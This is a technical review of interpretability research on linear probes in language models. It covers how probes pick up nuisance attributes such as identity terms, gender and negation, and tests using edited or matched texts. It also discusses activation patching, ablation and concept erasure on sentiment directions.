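In both columns, every toxic comment scores above every harmless one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, however common each kind of comment is. But adding a harmless mention of a religious group to the last comment changes only the second score, from 0 to 0.5.

Klein divides this shift by the class gap to get the nuisance sensitivity. The class gap is the difference between the average scores of toxic and harmless comments when mentions are equally common in both. Under the second score, toxic comments average 1.25 and harmless ones 0.25, so the gap is 1 and the nuisance sensitivity is 0.5. At a sensitivity of 1, changing only the nuisance attribute would move the score as far as changing the class.

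Probes pick up this sensitivity from their training data. Suppose the activations are h = Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. If 90% of the toxic training comments and 10% of the harmless ones mention a religious group, the difference of means is

u + (0.9 − 0.1)v = u + 0.8v.

Adding a mention to a text adds v to its activations and raises the score by 0.8, while making the text toxic raises it by 1, so the sensitivity is 0.8. In Klein's simulations of this setup, the ordinary probes all had sensitivities of about 0.75. If mentions are equally common in both classes, the difference of means is just u and the sensitivity is 0.

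Balanced data solve only part of the problem, because u and v may not be orthogonal. If they aren't, the difference of means is still u, but adding v changes the score by u·v, their cosine similarity.

### How far real probes move

Klein tested this with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in four settings, each with one target and one nuisance attribute. For each setting, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes on samples of 2,000 texts, using ten fitting methods at each of seven layers. In the main condition, the target and the nuisance attribute agreed in 90% of the training texts. In another condition, they were unrelated.

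Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the other edits. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, the model swapped pronouns, first names and other gendered words. In Amazon reviews, it added or removed a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

Edits like these can easily change more than intended. Two other checks address this. First, two language models judged each pair without being told which text was edited. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the target was unchanged, the edited text was no less fluent, and there was no other major change of meaning. Second, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. These moved typical scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap, so the probes don't react strongly to rewording alone.

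The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The best AUROCs were between 0.966 and 0.998.

| Target | Nuisance attribute | Edits kept | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service (restaurant reviews) | Opinion of the food | 41% of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse (biographies) | Gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
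| Negative sentiment (Amazon reviews) | Negation | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment (Amazon reviews) | First person | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In the worst case, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved a "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. AUROC alone gave no reason to prefer the probe with a sensitivity of 0.54 to this one, at 0.83. Accuracy didn't reliably predict sensitivity among somewhat weaker probes either. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

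When the edit changed the opinion of the service, which was the target, every top probe's score moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap. Checking that a probe responds to its target therefore doesn't help to choose between these probes. They differed more in their sensitivity to food, which ranged from about zero to 0.89.

The restaurant figures are the most striking but the least certain. They come from 86 edits that passed both judges, and the judges agreed only moderately. Klein could check the judges against human labels in this setting. The judges rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the intended opinion, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. But they also rejected half of the good edits, so the accepted ones may not be typical. With all 210 edits included, the sensitivities of the top Qwen probes were even higher, between 0.61 and 1.15. The placebo edits were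 also smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites, so they don't show how much a neutral rewrite of the same size would change the score.

### Negation and first person

The two Amazon settings use similar reviews and the same target, so comparing them can help explain the probes' sensitivity. Negation naturally occurs more often in the negative reviews (64%) than in the positive ones (30%), while first-person words occur about equally often in both (66% and 68%). If probes picked up a nuisance attribute because it ordinarily correlates with sentiment, they would be more sensitive to negation than to first-person words.

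The typical probe trained on correlated data had a sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. This sensitivity depended on the correlation in the probe's own training sample, which Klein had created by choosing which reviews to include. When the sample was balanced, the top probes' net sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for both attributes.

Negation is harder to test because it is part of how people express an opinion. Probes trained on balanced data scored reviews as slightly more negative after a negation was removed, whereas reliance on negation words would have made the scores more positive. Klein suggests that the edits caused this, since changing "not good" to "bad" also makes the complaint stronger. Two other language models checked 50 of the accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or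 having left the text broken. A small change in score after a negation edit may therefore correctly reflect a slightly different opinion.

### How much correlation is too much?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences, each labelled for sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and progressively increased the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data. They then measured how closely each probe's output followed its own label in two language models, Pythia 70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. The probes continued to perform well up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond that.

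The two results differ less than they appear to, because the studies describe correlation differently. When two balanced yes-or-no attributes agree in 90% of texts, their correlation coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the correlation at which Mueller and colleagues' probes began to fail. Klein also trained probes on texts in which the attributes agreed 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.4. The top probes' sensitivity was then at most 0.14 for gender, negation and first person. Only the restaurant probes remained clearly sensitive, at up to 0.54 in Qwen.

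The restaurant setting differs because the two attributes, food and service, are nearly the same. Praise for one shares most of its vocabulary with praise for the other, and their directions in the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. A difference-of-means probe reacted to food even after training on balanced data, as the formula u·v predicts. Klein estimated its sensitivity from the geometry alone with an average error of 0.11. Logistic probes did better because they can be less aligned with a direction that doesn't help separate the classes. The logistic probe that did best on Qwen's validation data had a sensitivity of 0.13, and its counterpart in Gemma had none.

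Toxicity probably resembles the restaurant case more than the biographies. Anger, swearing and negative sentiment share much of their language with insults, so balancing a dataset for them may not be enough to separate toxicity from them. The sentiment and subject area in Mueller and colleagues' work have little in common, which makes them easy to separate.

How strong a correlation matters in practice also depends on the dataset. In the biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so Klein's 90% condition is realistic there. The first-person correlation was a deliberate stress test.

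### Identity terms in toxicity probes

Klein ran the same experiment on Civil Comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance attribute. In the correlated condition, 90% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones mentioned one of these groups. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma.

Identity terms could account for most of the probes' apparent skill at detecting toxicity. Suppose a toxic comment mentions a group with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. If we pair a toxic comment with a harmless one, only the toxic comment mentions a group in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both do or neither does, and each of these ties counts as half. A probe that detected only group mentions would therefore have an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

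Klein compared only toxic comments that mentioned neither Muslims nor gay people with harmless comments that mentioned one of these groups. The toxic comment should score higher, but with the top probes it did so in just 35% to 41% of pairs in Qwen and 29% to 43% in Gemma. These probes would flag a harmless remark about Muslims or gay people more often than an insult aimed at someone else. Perspective API once had a similar but less severe fault with the word "gay".

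This comparison uses only real comments, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the edits, which was poor here. In one set of comments, Klein replaced words for Muslims and LGBTQ people with words for Christians and straight people, and in another, changed "Christian" to "Muslim". Both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in the first set and 29% in the second. Swaps usually failed because they changed what the comment claimed. If a comment complains that a baker discriminated against a gay couple, making the couple straight turns a familiar event into an odd one. One judge also thought that about half of the swaps in the first set had changed the comment's toxicity, while the other thought that none had.

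That disagreement reflects the difficulty of changing the group a remark is about without changing its toxicity. Some stereotypes attach to one group and not another, so whether a remark is hateful can depend on the group, and such an edit may then be impossible. On the minority of swaps that passed, the top probes' scores moved by 0.24 to 0.45 of the class gap in Qwen and 0.30 to 0.50 in Gemma, which agrees with the result from unedited comments.

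Probes trained on balanced data now scored the toxic comment higher in 81% to 84% of the difficult pairs, and swapping the group hardly changed the scores. The best AUROC on balanced test data was also lower, at 0.83 to 0.84. This is the better estimate of how well these probes separate toxic from harmless comments when identity terms don't help.

### Making a probe less sensitive

Balancing the training data is the simplest remedy, but a researcher may have too few texts of the rarer kinds, such as harmless comments about a group that is usually attacked. Klein tried two alternatives that need labels for the nuisance attribute but no edited texts.

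The first method changes only how the researcher chooses among trained probes. The researcher picks the probe that does best on texts whose target and nuisance labels differ, such as toxic comments that mention no group and harmless comments that mention one, rather than the probe with the highest AUROC on validation texts.

The second is nuisance erasure. For each of the two classes, the researcher subtracts the average activations of texts without the nuisance attribute from the average of texts with it, which gives one direction per class. The researcher then removes the activations' components along both directions and fits a logistic regression to what remains.

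The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe in Qwen after correlated training. The last column is the AUROC lost by using the third method instead of the first.

| Setting | Highest AUROC | Best where target and nuisance disagree | Same rule, with erased probes available | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
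| Sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Toxicity / identity | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.034 |

Erasure helped in every setting but didn't always remove the problem. It deletes only the average difference between texts with and without the attribute, and rewriting the opinion of the food may also change the activations in other ways.

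AUROC falls most for toxicity, where some loss is unavoidable. Identity terms correlate with the toxicity labels in the test texts just as they do in the training texts, so a probe that ignores these terms loses information that helps predict the test labels. Whether this loss matters depends on the probe's purpose. Relying on identity terms may be reasonable for predicting labels on more comments from the same source, but not for claiming that a direction measures toxicity or for using the probe on another forum.

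### The same event in different tones

Removing a property from a text shows whether a particular score depends on it. A related design measures how much of the difference between positive and negative texts is common to all of them. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the event fixed while varying sentiment, tone and audience. Its 3,536 texts describe 221 everyday events. Each event has a positive and a negative version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers).

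One event is a restaurant changing a reservation time on a Monday. In the casual negative version, a confusing message made the guests wait longer. In the formal one, the notification was "inadequately communicated" and the patrons suffered unnecessary delays. GPT-4o wrote the texts. A human annotator checked 80 pairs and found the event, sentiment and intended tone or audience correct in all of them.

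For each pairing of an event with a tone or audience, the researchers subtracted the activations of the negative version from those of the positive version. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average difference on the new events pointed almost exactly along the sentiment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975, but the direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

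A shared sentiment direction can capture a small part of each pair's difference and still match the average difference. Suppose there are only two pairs of texts, with differences (2, 4) and (2, −4), and the shared direction lies along the first axis. Each difference has a squared length of 4 + 16 = 20, of which the shared direction captures 4, or 20%. The average of the two differences is (2, 0), which lies exactly along the shared direction because the second components cancel out.

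Real differences don't cancel as completely, but there are many more of them. The average for tone on the new events covers 33 events in four tones, or 132 differences. If the shared direction captures 20% of each difference and the remaining 80% varies independently, averaging shrinks the remainder to 0.8/132, or about 0.006, and the cosine similarity is √(0.2/0.206), or 0.985. The observed values are a little lower, as expected if the remainders are partly alike, for instance because the four versions of an event share some wording.

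A share of 17% to 30% is also large for a single direction. With about 4,000 activations, an arbitrary direction would capture around 0.03% of a vector's squared length on average. One direction that captures a fifth of the difference between almost any positive text and its negative counterpart is a substantial regularity, and it may be enough for a probe to classify them.

After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues tried to identify the tone of an unseen pair from the remainder, by finding the tone whose average remainder was closest. Their accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of runs with shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points. The model therefore represents the difference between good and bad news somewhat differently in formal and casual texts. Removing the three dimensions that best distinguished the tones roughly halved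 the measures of tone structure, while removing three random dimensions left them unchanged.

Du and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't fully describe how these models represent sentiment. But their design keeps the event the same while the wording varies. A formal complaint uses "inadequately communicated" where a casual one uses "confusing", so the remainder would differ between tones even if it reflected only vocabulary. Repeating the analysis with static word embeddings would show how much the model's layers add.

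Some evidence suggests that the tone structure extends beyond this one set of generated texts. A direction for formal versus casual writing correctly ordered 18 of 20 matched pairs by a human writer. The researchers also removed the part of each tone direction that overlapped with sentiment and added the rest to Llama's activations while it generated text. A model acting as judge preferred the tone of the resulting text in 93% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested sentiment. Tone and sentiment can therefore be changed largely separately, at least in Llama.

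### Emotion without emotion words

Matched texts can also show whether a probe for emotion detects more than emotion words, which the tweet results left open, but this depends on what the texts have in common. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) kept the topic fixed in sentences such as one about being accepted to a PhD programme and one about being rejected. Compared with a neutral sentence on the same topic, the good news shifted three small models' next-word predictions towards positive words and the bad news shifted them towards negative ones in 69% to 85% of cases. A model that responded only to the topic would have shifted the same way both times, so this rules out topic detection, but the models could still be reacting only to the words "accepted" and "rejected".

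A stricter test uses texts without emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) drew on a clinical psychologist's training for its 96 short scenes, which convey eight emotions entirely through what happens. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn beside a photograph. Each scene has a neutral counterpart on the same kind of topic. Across six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes separated emotional from neutral scenes with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000, reaching that level within the first 40% of the layers.

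Identifying which emotion a scene conveys was harder. Probes for the eight emotions had AUROCs of nearly 1 on ordinary texts with emotion words and 0.93 to 0.99 on the scenes without them, and the drop was largest for the smallest models. Probes trained on the ordinary texts still scored between 0.81 and 0.94 when Keeman applied them to the scenes. These probes had evidently learned something more general than a list of emotion words, although they depended on those words to some extent.

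With such a small dataset, the probe may have reached a perfect AUROC by detecting vividness instead of emotion, since the emotional scenes are vivid and the neutral ones are flat. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid descriptions of things like watchmaking and cave formations and scored them with the probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The average predicted probability of emotion was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. The same descriptions had averaged 0.32 at the token embeddings, so the model's layers helped to distinguish vividness from emotion.

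That result rules out vividness alone as the explanation. But the vivid descriptions were written to exclude relationships between people, and the neutral scenes that did include people were not vivid. No control text combined the two, so a probe that responded to people in vividly described situations could have passed both tests.

In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) later released a larger collection of 192 matched pairs, in which the neutral texts are closer to their emotional counterparts. In one pair, a father looks at his daughter's college fund statement. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on the withdrawal forms. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by 4% and his brother had only co-signed the account. Both versions have the same people, objects and length.

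The emotional and neutral texts still differ in their words. A standard sentiment word list could separate them far above chance, using words like "death" and "wrong" that describe the situation without naming an emotion. Keeman's checks used ready-made word lists and classifiers. A classifier trained on word counts from the scenes themselves would be a harder baseline to beat, because it could learn that words like "withdrawal" and "urn" go with emotional scenes. Keeman also wrote the original scenes alone and had no independent readers confirm which emotions they convey.

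### Sarcasm

Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of an opinion without changing its words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, used this to test a system that sets a robot's facial expressions from a language model's activations. They built 200 sets of three short texts, each with a sentence of context followed by a quotation. In the sarcastic text, a positive remark follows bad news. The sincere text has the same remark after good news, and the third has an openly negative remark after the same bad news.

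To score valence, the researchers used the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each word. They averaged its rows for the 50 most pleasant words and subtracted the average for the 50 most unpleasant. This gave them a valence direction without having to train a probe. Scores along this direction range from −1 to 1. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the same remark scored 0.19 lower when it was sarcastic than when it was sincere. At the main positive word, such as "well", the score dropped by 0.22. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results.

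The score therefore depends on more than the words of the remark, whereas a probe based on the remark's word counts would give the same score in both contexts. It is less clear whether the score reflects sarcasm. One context is bad news and the other is good news, and attention carries information from the context into the later tokens, so a score that simply mixed the mood of the context with that of the remark would fall in the same way.

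Another result fits this simpler explanation. In 81.5% of the sets, the sarcastic text and the openly negative one scored within 0.15 of each other. Both texts contain the same bad news, so they would score nearly the same if the score depended mostly on the context. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the score reflects the situation and not just the words' usual associations, which is true under either explanation.

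A sincere positive remark after bad news would help separate the explanations. If it rains throughout a wedding and the bride says she had a wonderful day, she may well mean it despite the rain. A score that tracks what the speaker means should stay high for her and fall for a guest who says the same words sarcastically. A similar test for implicit hate could use a compliment that is sincere about one person but repeats a demeaning stereotype when said about another.

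## Experiments that change activations and watch the output

Editing a text can show which property a probe responds to, but not whether the model uses that property. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. For example, Suau and colleagues damped toxicity neurons, Waldis and colleagues skipped layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors. More targeted experiments change one direction and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged.

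### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number x, computes three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output because its weight is zero.

Real models have many directions like h₁. In GPT-2 Small, the 3,072 neurons of a feed-forward block affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the rest of the model. The neurons' activations can still vary along these directions from text to text, and fitting a probe doesn't avoid them.

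The residual stream is different because many later components read from it. Makelov and colleagues looked three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and found no direction that all later components ignored. But information in the residual stream can go unused from a given layer onwards. An earlier layer may have used it and left it in the running sum, or it may matter only for some outputs. For example, a model can complete "in spite" with "of" without using the sentiment of the review.

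### Four ways to change activations

Ablation removes something and measures the damage. A researcher can set activations to zero or, since zero may be a value they never normally take, to their average over a dataset. To ablate a single direction d of length 1, the researcher replaces only the projection onto it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d + c·d,

where c is the average of h·d over the dataset.

Activation patching takes the new values from another text:

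1. Run the model on one text, such as "This movie was great", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a counterpart of the same length, such as "This movie was terrible".
3. During the second run, replace some of the activations with the stored ones and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the first text.

Patching can also be limited to one direction. If h_A comes from the first text and h_B from the second, the patched vector is

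h_B′ = h_B + (h_A·d − h_B·d)d.

Steering adds a direction d to an activation h at a chosen strength α, so that h′ = h + αd. It needs no second text, but a large α can produce activations that no text would. Steering therefore shows how a direction can affect the output, which may differ from its effect in normal use.

Concept erasure tries to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict a label. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes it reduces to

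h′ = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the researcher knows each text's label, an even smaller change is enough. With equally many toxic and harmless texts, it moves every toxic text by −δ/2 and every harmless one by +δ/2.

After erasure, both classes have the same average, and no logistic probe can have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. Suppose three toxic texts score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction and three harmless texts all score 0. Both classes average 0, but the toxic text scores higher in two thirds of the pairs. Nonlinear traces of the label can also remain, and later layers might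 use them.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an influential erasure experiment in *Amnesic Probing*. They used an older method that trains a linear classifier to predict a property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied it to BERT's activations just before the word-prediction step, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

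| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
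| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Before any erasure, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy because it could see the words it had to predict. Erasing information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could read it with 85% accuracy. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than five for random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

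The last row is weaker evidence, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions is destructive. The number of directions removed also depends partly on the method. The method used here removed 36 for the start of a phrase, a two-class property for which LEACE would remove at most one.

The researchers repeated the test with the words hidden, which is how BERT was trained. Accuracy was 57% to 58% before anything was erased. Erasing phrase boundaries lowered it by one or two points, and erasing the coarse part of speech lowered it by 24. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at this point.

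### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of whether models use sentiment. They reported it in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* and published a revised version as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024). Their main experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

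The researchers started with reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". A model that follows the sentiment should continue with a word like "great" or "terrible". They used 55 adjectives to find the sentiment direction and kept another 30 for testing.

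Five methods were each used to find a sentiment direction in the residual stream at the adjective. Three were the difference of means, logistic regression and principal component analysis. The fourth, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels and subtracts one cluster's average from the other's. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that changes the model's next word the most when patched between a positive and a negative review, rather than one that separates the two classes.

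In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, compared with 0.02 or less for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues therefore consider them noisy approximations of one sentiment direction. That description fits GPT-2 and Pythia better than it fits some other models they tried. In StableLM 3B, for example, the k-means direction and the one optimised for its effect on the output had a similarity of only 0.30.

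The direction also picks out emotional words in ordinary text. The researchers took the tokens with the most extreme scores from a collection of web pages and asked GPT-4 whether each was positive or negative in context. For GPT-2 Small, GPT-4's labels matched the scores for 81% to 91% of these tokens, depending on the method. Tokens with middling scores were mostly neutral.

### How negation reverses the score

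In GPT-2 Small, the direction's score at "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers. In "I don't like you", the score at "like" changes from positive to negative. If the direction only recorded which words are usually positive, the score at "fail" would not depend on the sentence. A general upward or downward drift in scores couldn't explain both changes.

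Tigges and colleagues tested this on 27 similar phrases, comparing the score at the negated word after the first layer with the score after the tenth.

| Direction | Phrases in which the sign changed | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| Optimised for effect | 96% | 107% |
| k-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| Principal component | 78% | 44% |

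The last column is relative to the original score. It presumably gives the size of the reversed score, since a change of less than 100% couldn't reverse the sign.

In GPT-2, part of the mechanism involves an attention head in the second layer and a neuron two layers later. In "I would not hesitate", the head moves information from "not" to "hesitate", but in "I would always hesitate" it doesn't attend to "always". The neuron becomes active at "hesitate" only after a negation, and its output points largely along the sentiment direction. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so this works only because "not" comes before "hesitate".

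The experiment used only 27 phrases and one small model, so the exact percentages are not very informative, but the changes are too consistent to be chance. As with Claude's emotion vectors, a probe has to be applied to a later layer for its output to reflect the negation.

### What happens when the direction is patched

The researchers then swapped only the activations' projection onto each direction between positive and negative texts in Pythia 1.4B. They measured how this changed the difference between the model's scores for positive and negative next words. An effect of 100% means the difference changes sign but keeps its size, so at 50% the model has no preference. They also tested the same directions on phrases from SST, each followed by "Review Sentiment:", which the model had to complete with "Positive" or "Negative".

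| Direction | Template reviews: effect | Template reviews: answers reversed | SST: effect | SST: answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for effect | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
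| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even the k-means direction, found without labels from a few dozen adjectives, reversed 15% of the answers on real film reviews, while a random direction reversed under 1%. The model's answer therefore depends on something that lies partly along these directions. The effects were much smaller on SST than on the template reviews, perhaps because the wording varies more and the patch is less likely to line up with the words that matter. The test used 460 pairs of phrases that had equal numbers of tokens and that the model had classified correctly. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result, so all are slightly too high.

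Optimising two directions instead of one reduced the effect on SST to 42.8%, and optimising three reduced it to 35.9%. The extra dimensions seem to have fitted peculiarities of the template.

### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues ran ablations on Pythia 2.8B, using SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the optimised sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. On longer IMDB reviews, ablating the sentiment direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

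Random directions are a weak control here, because activations usually vary little along them, so ablating them changes little. When Khan and colleagues made their random changes as large as their emotion changes, most of the apparent effect disappeared. The 38-point drop is far larger than any they found, but part of it may come from the size of the change to the activations.

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop almost half as large as the full effect. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector lowered accuracy to 81%. Nearly all the information at commas that helps the model classify the review therefore seems to lie along this direction.

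A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have moved sentiment information to it from other words. It probably does this because a comma is often the first position where a left-to-right model has access to a whole clause. The model can then get the clause's sentiment from one place when it processes later tokens. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization.

One experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers patched the vectors that attention copies from earlier tokens. They kept the amount of attention each token received fixed, so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered ones. The model's preference for the right answer weakened by 38% when they patched the phrases before the commas, by 37% when they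 patched only the commas and full stops, and by 75% when they patched everything.

Punctuation mattered more when the question came later. With no irrelevant text after each character's preference, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, and with 22 irrelevant tokens it had 1.15 times the effect. The researchers repeated the original comma experiment on six other models with up to 7 billion parameters. Punctuation mattered in all of them. Patching it had six times the effect of patching the phrases in Mistral 7B, but a smaller effect than patching the phrases in Gemma 2B.

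The sentiment direction is only part of the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, nine attention heads account for much of the behaviour on template reviews. Patching these heads at the adjective and verb reversed 97% of the answers, while patching only their component along the sentiment direction reversed 58%.

### Can patching create the effect it measures?

A direction that controls the output when patched may not be one the model normally uses. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. They combine the two into the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Suppose x is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and the researcher patches along this direction from an input of 5. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output, 2h₂ + h₃, becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been changed to 5. But the network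 normally passes x through h₃, which the patch left unchanged. The patch changed the output because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs made h₂ nonzero, which never happens on a real input.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the model should identify the recipient as Mary. They searched for a direction encoding the order of the names, using the same optimisation method as in the sentiment study, and measured the percentage by which patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would mean the preference was gone.

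| Where the direction was | Effect of patching it | Effect without the part that is disconnected from the output | Effect of patching all activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the feed-forward direction's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching all the block's neurons together slightly strengthened the right answer, which suggests that the block doesn't normally pass on the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the direction found there, they removed the part that three attention heads known to matter for this task don't read. That direction kept nearly all its effect.

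Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected component. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that a model often combines several components, so a single component that removes half of the preference is significant.

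Wu and colleagues also apply the test to h₃, the activation that carries x in the toy network. After they remove the disconnected component, the same patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to wrongly reject h₃. But the output drops only because the remaining vector is left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works in a model where hundreds of directions do.

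The result with random weights is harder to dismiss, because if an optimised direction can control the output through an untrained block, control alone doesn't show where a model stores information. Wu and colleagues agree that researchers should train such directions on many examples and test them on different ones. Makelov and colleagues didn't do this in a second experiment, which used single pairs of facts.

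This problem is less likely to affect the sentiment study because it patched the residual stream. Four of its five directions also came from the activations alone, and patching them still had an effect of 63% to 74% on template reviews. It is less clear why the fifth direction, which was optimised for its effect on the output, had a larger effect. It may have captured sentiment more precisely, or it may have exploited pathways that the model rarely uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and include the simpler methods as a check.

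### Good and bad news at different depths

Patching one layer at a time can show where a property begins to affect the output. Venkatesh did this with the matched sentences about good and bad news in the three Llama and Qwen models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each of 100 topics, Venkatesh patched activations from the good or the bad news into a run on a neutral sentence and recorded the layer with the largest effect on the next word. That layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

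Venkatesh concludes that the model handles positive and negative sentiment through separate processes, not as two ends of one scale. This description can be equivalent to one with a single sentiment direction, although the two seem to conflict. If x is a direction for emotional words in general and y runs from negative to positive, then x + y is a direction for positive sentiment and x − y for negative sentiment.

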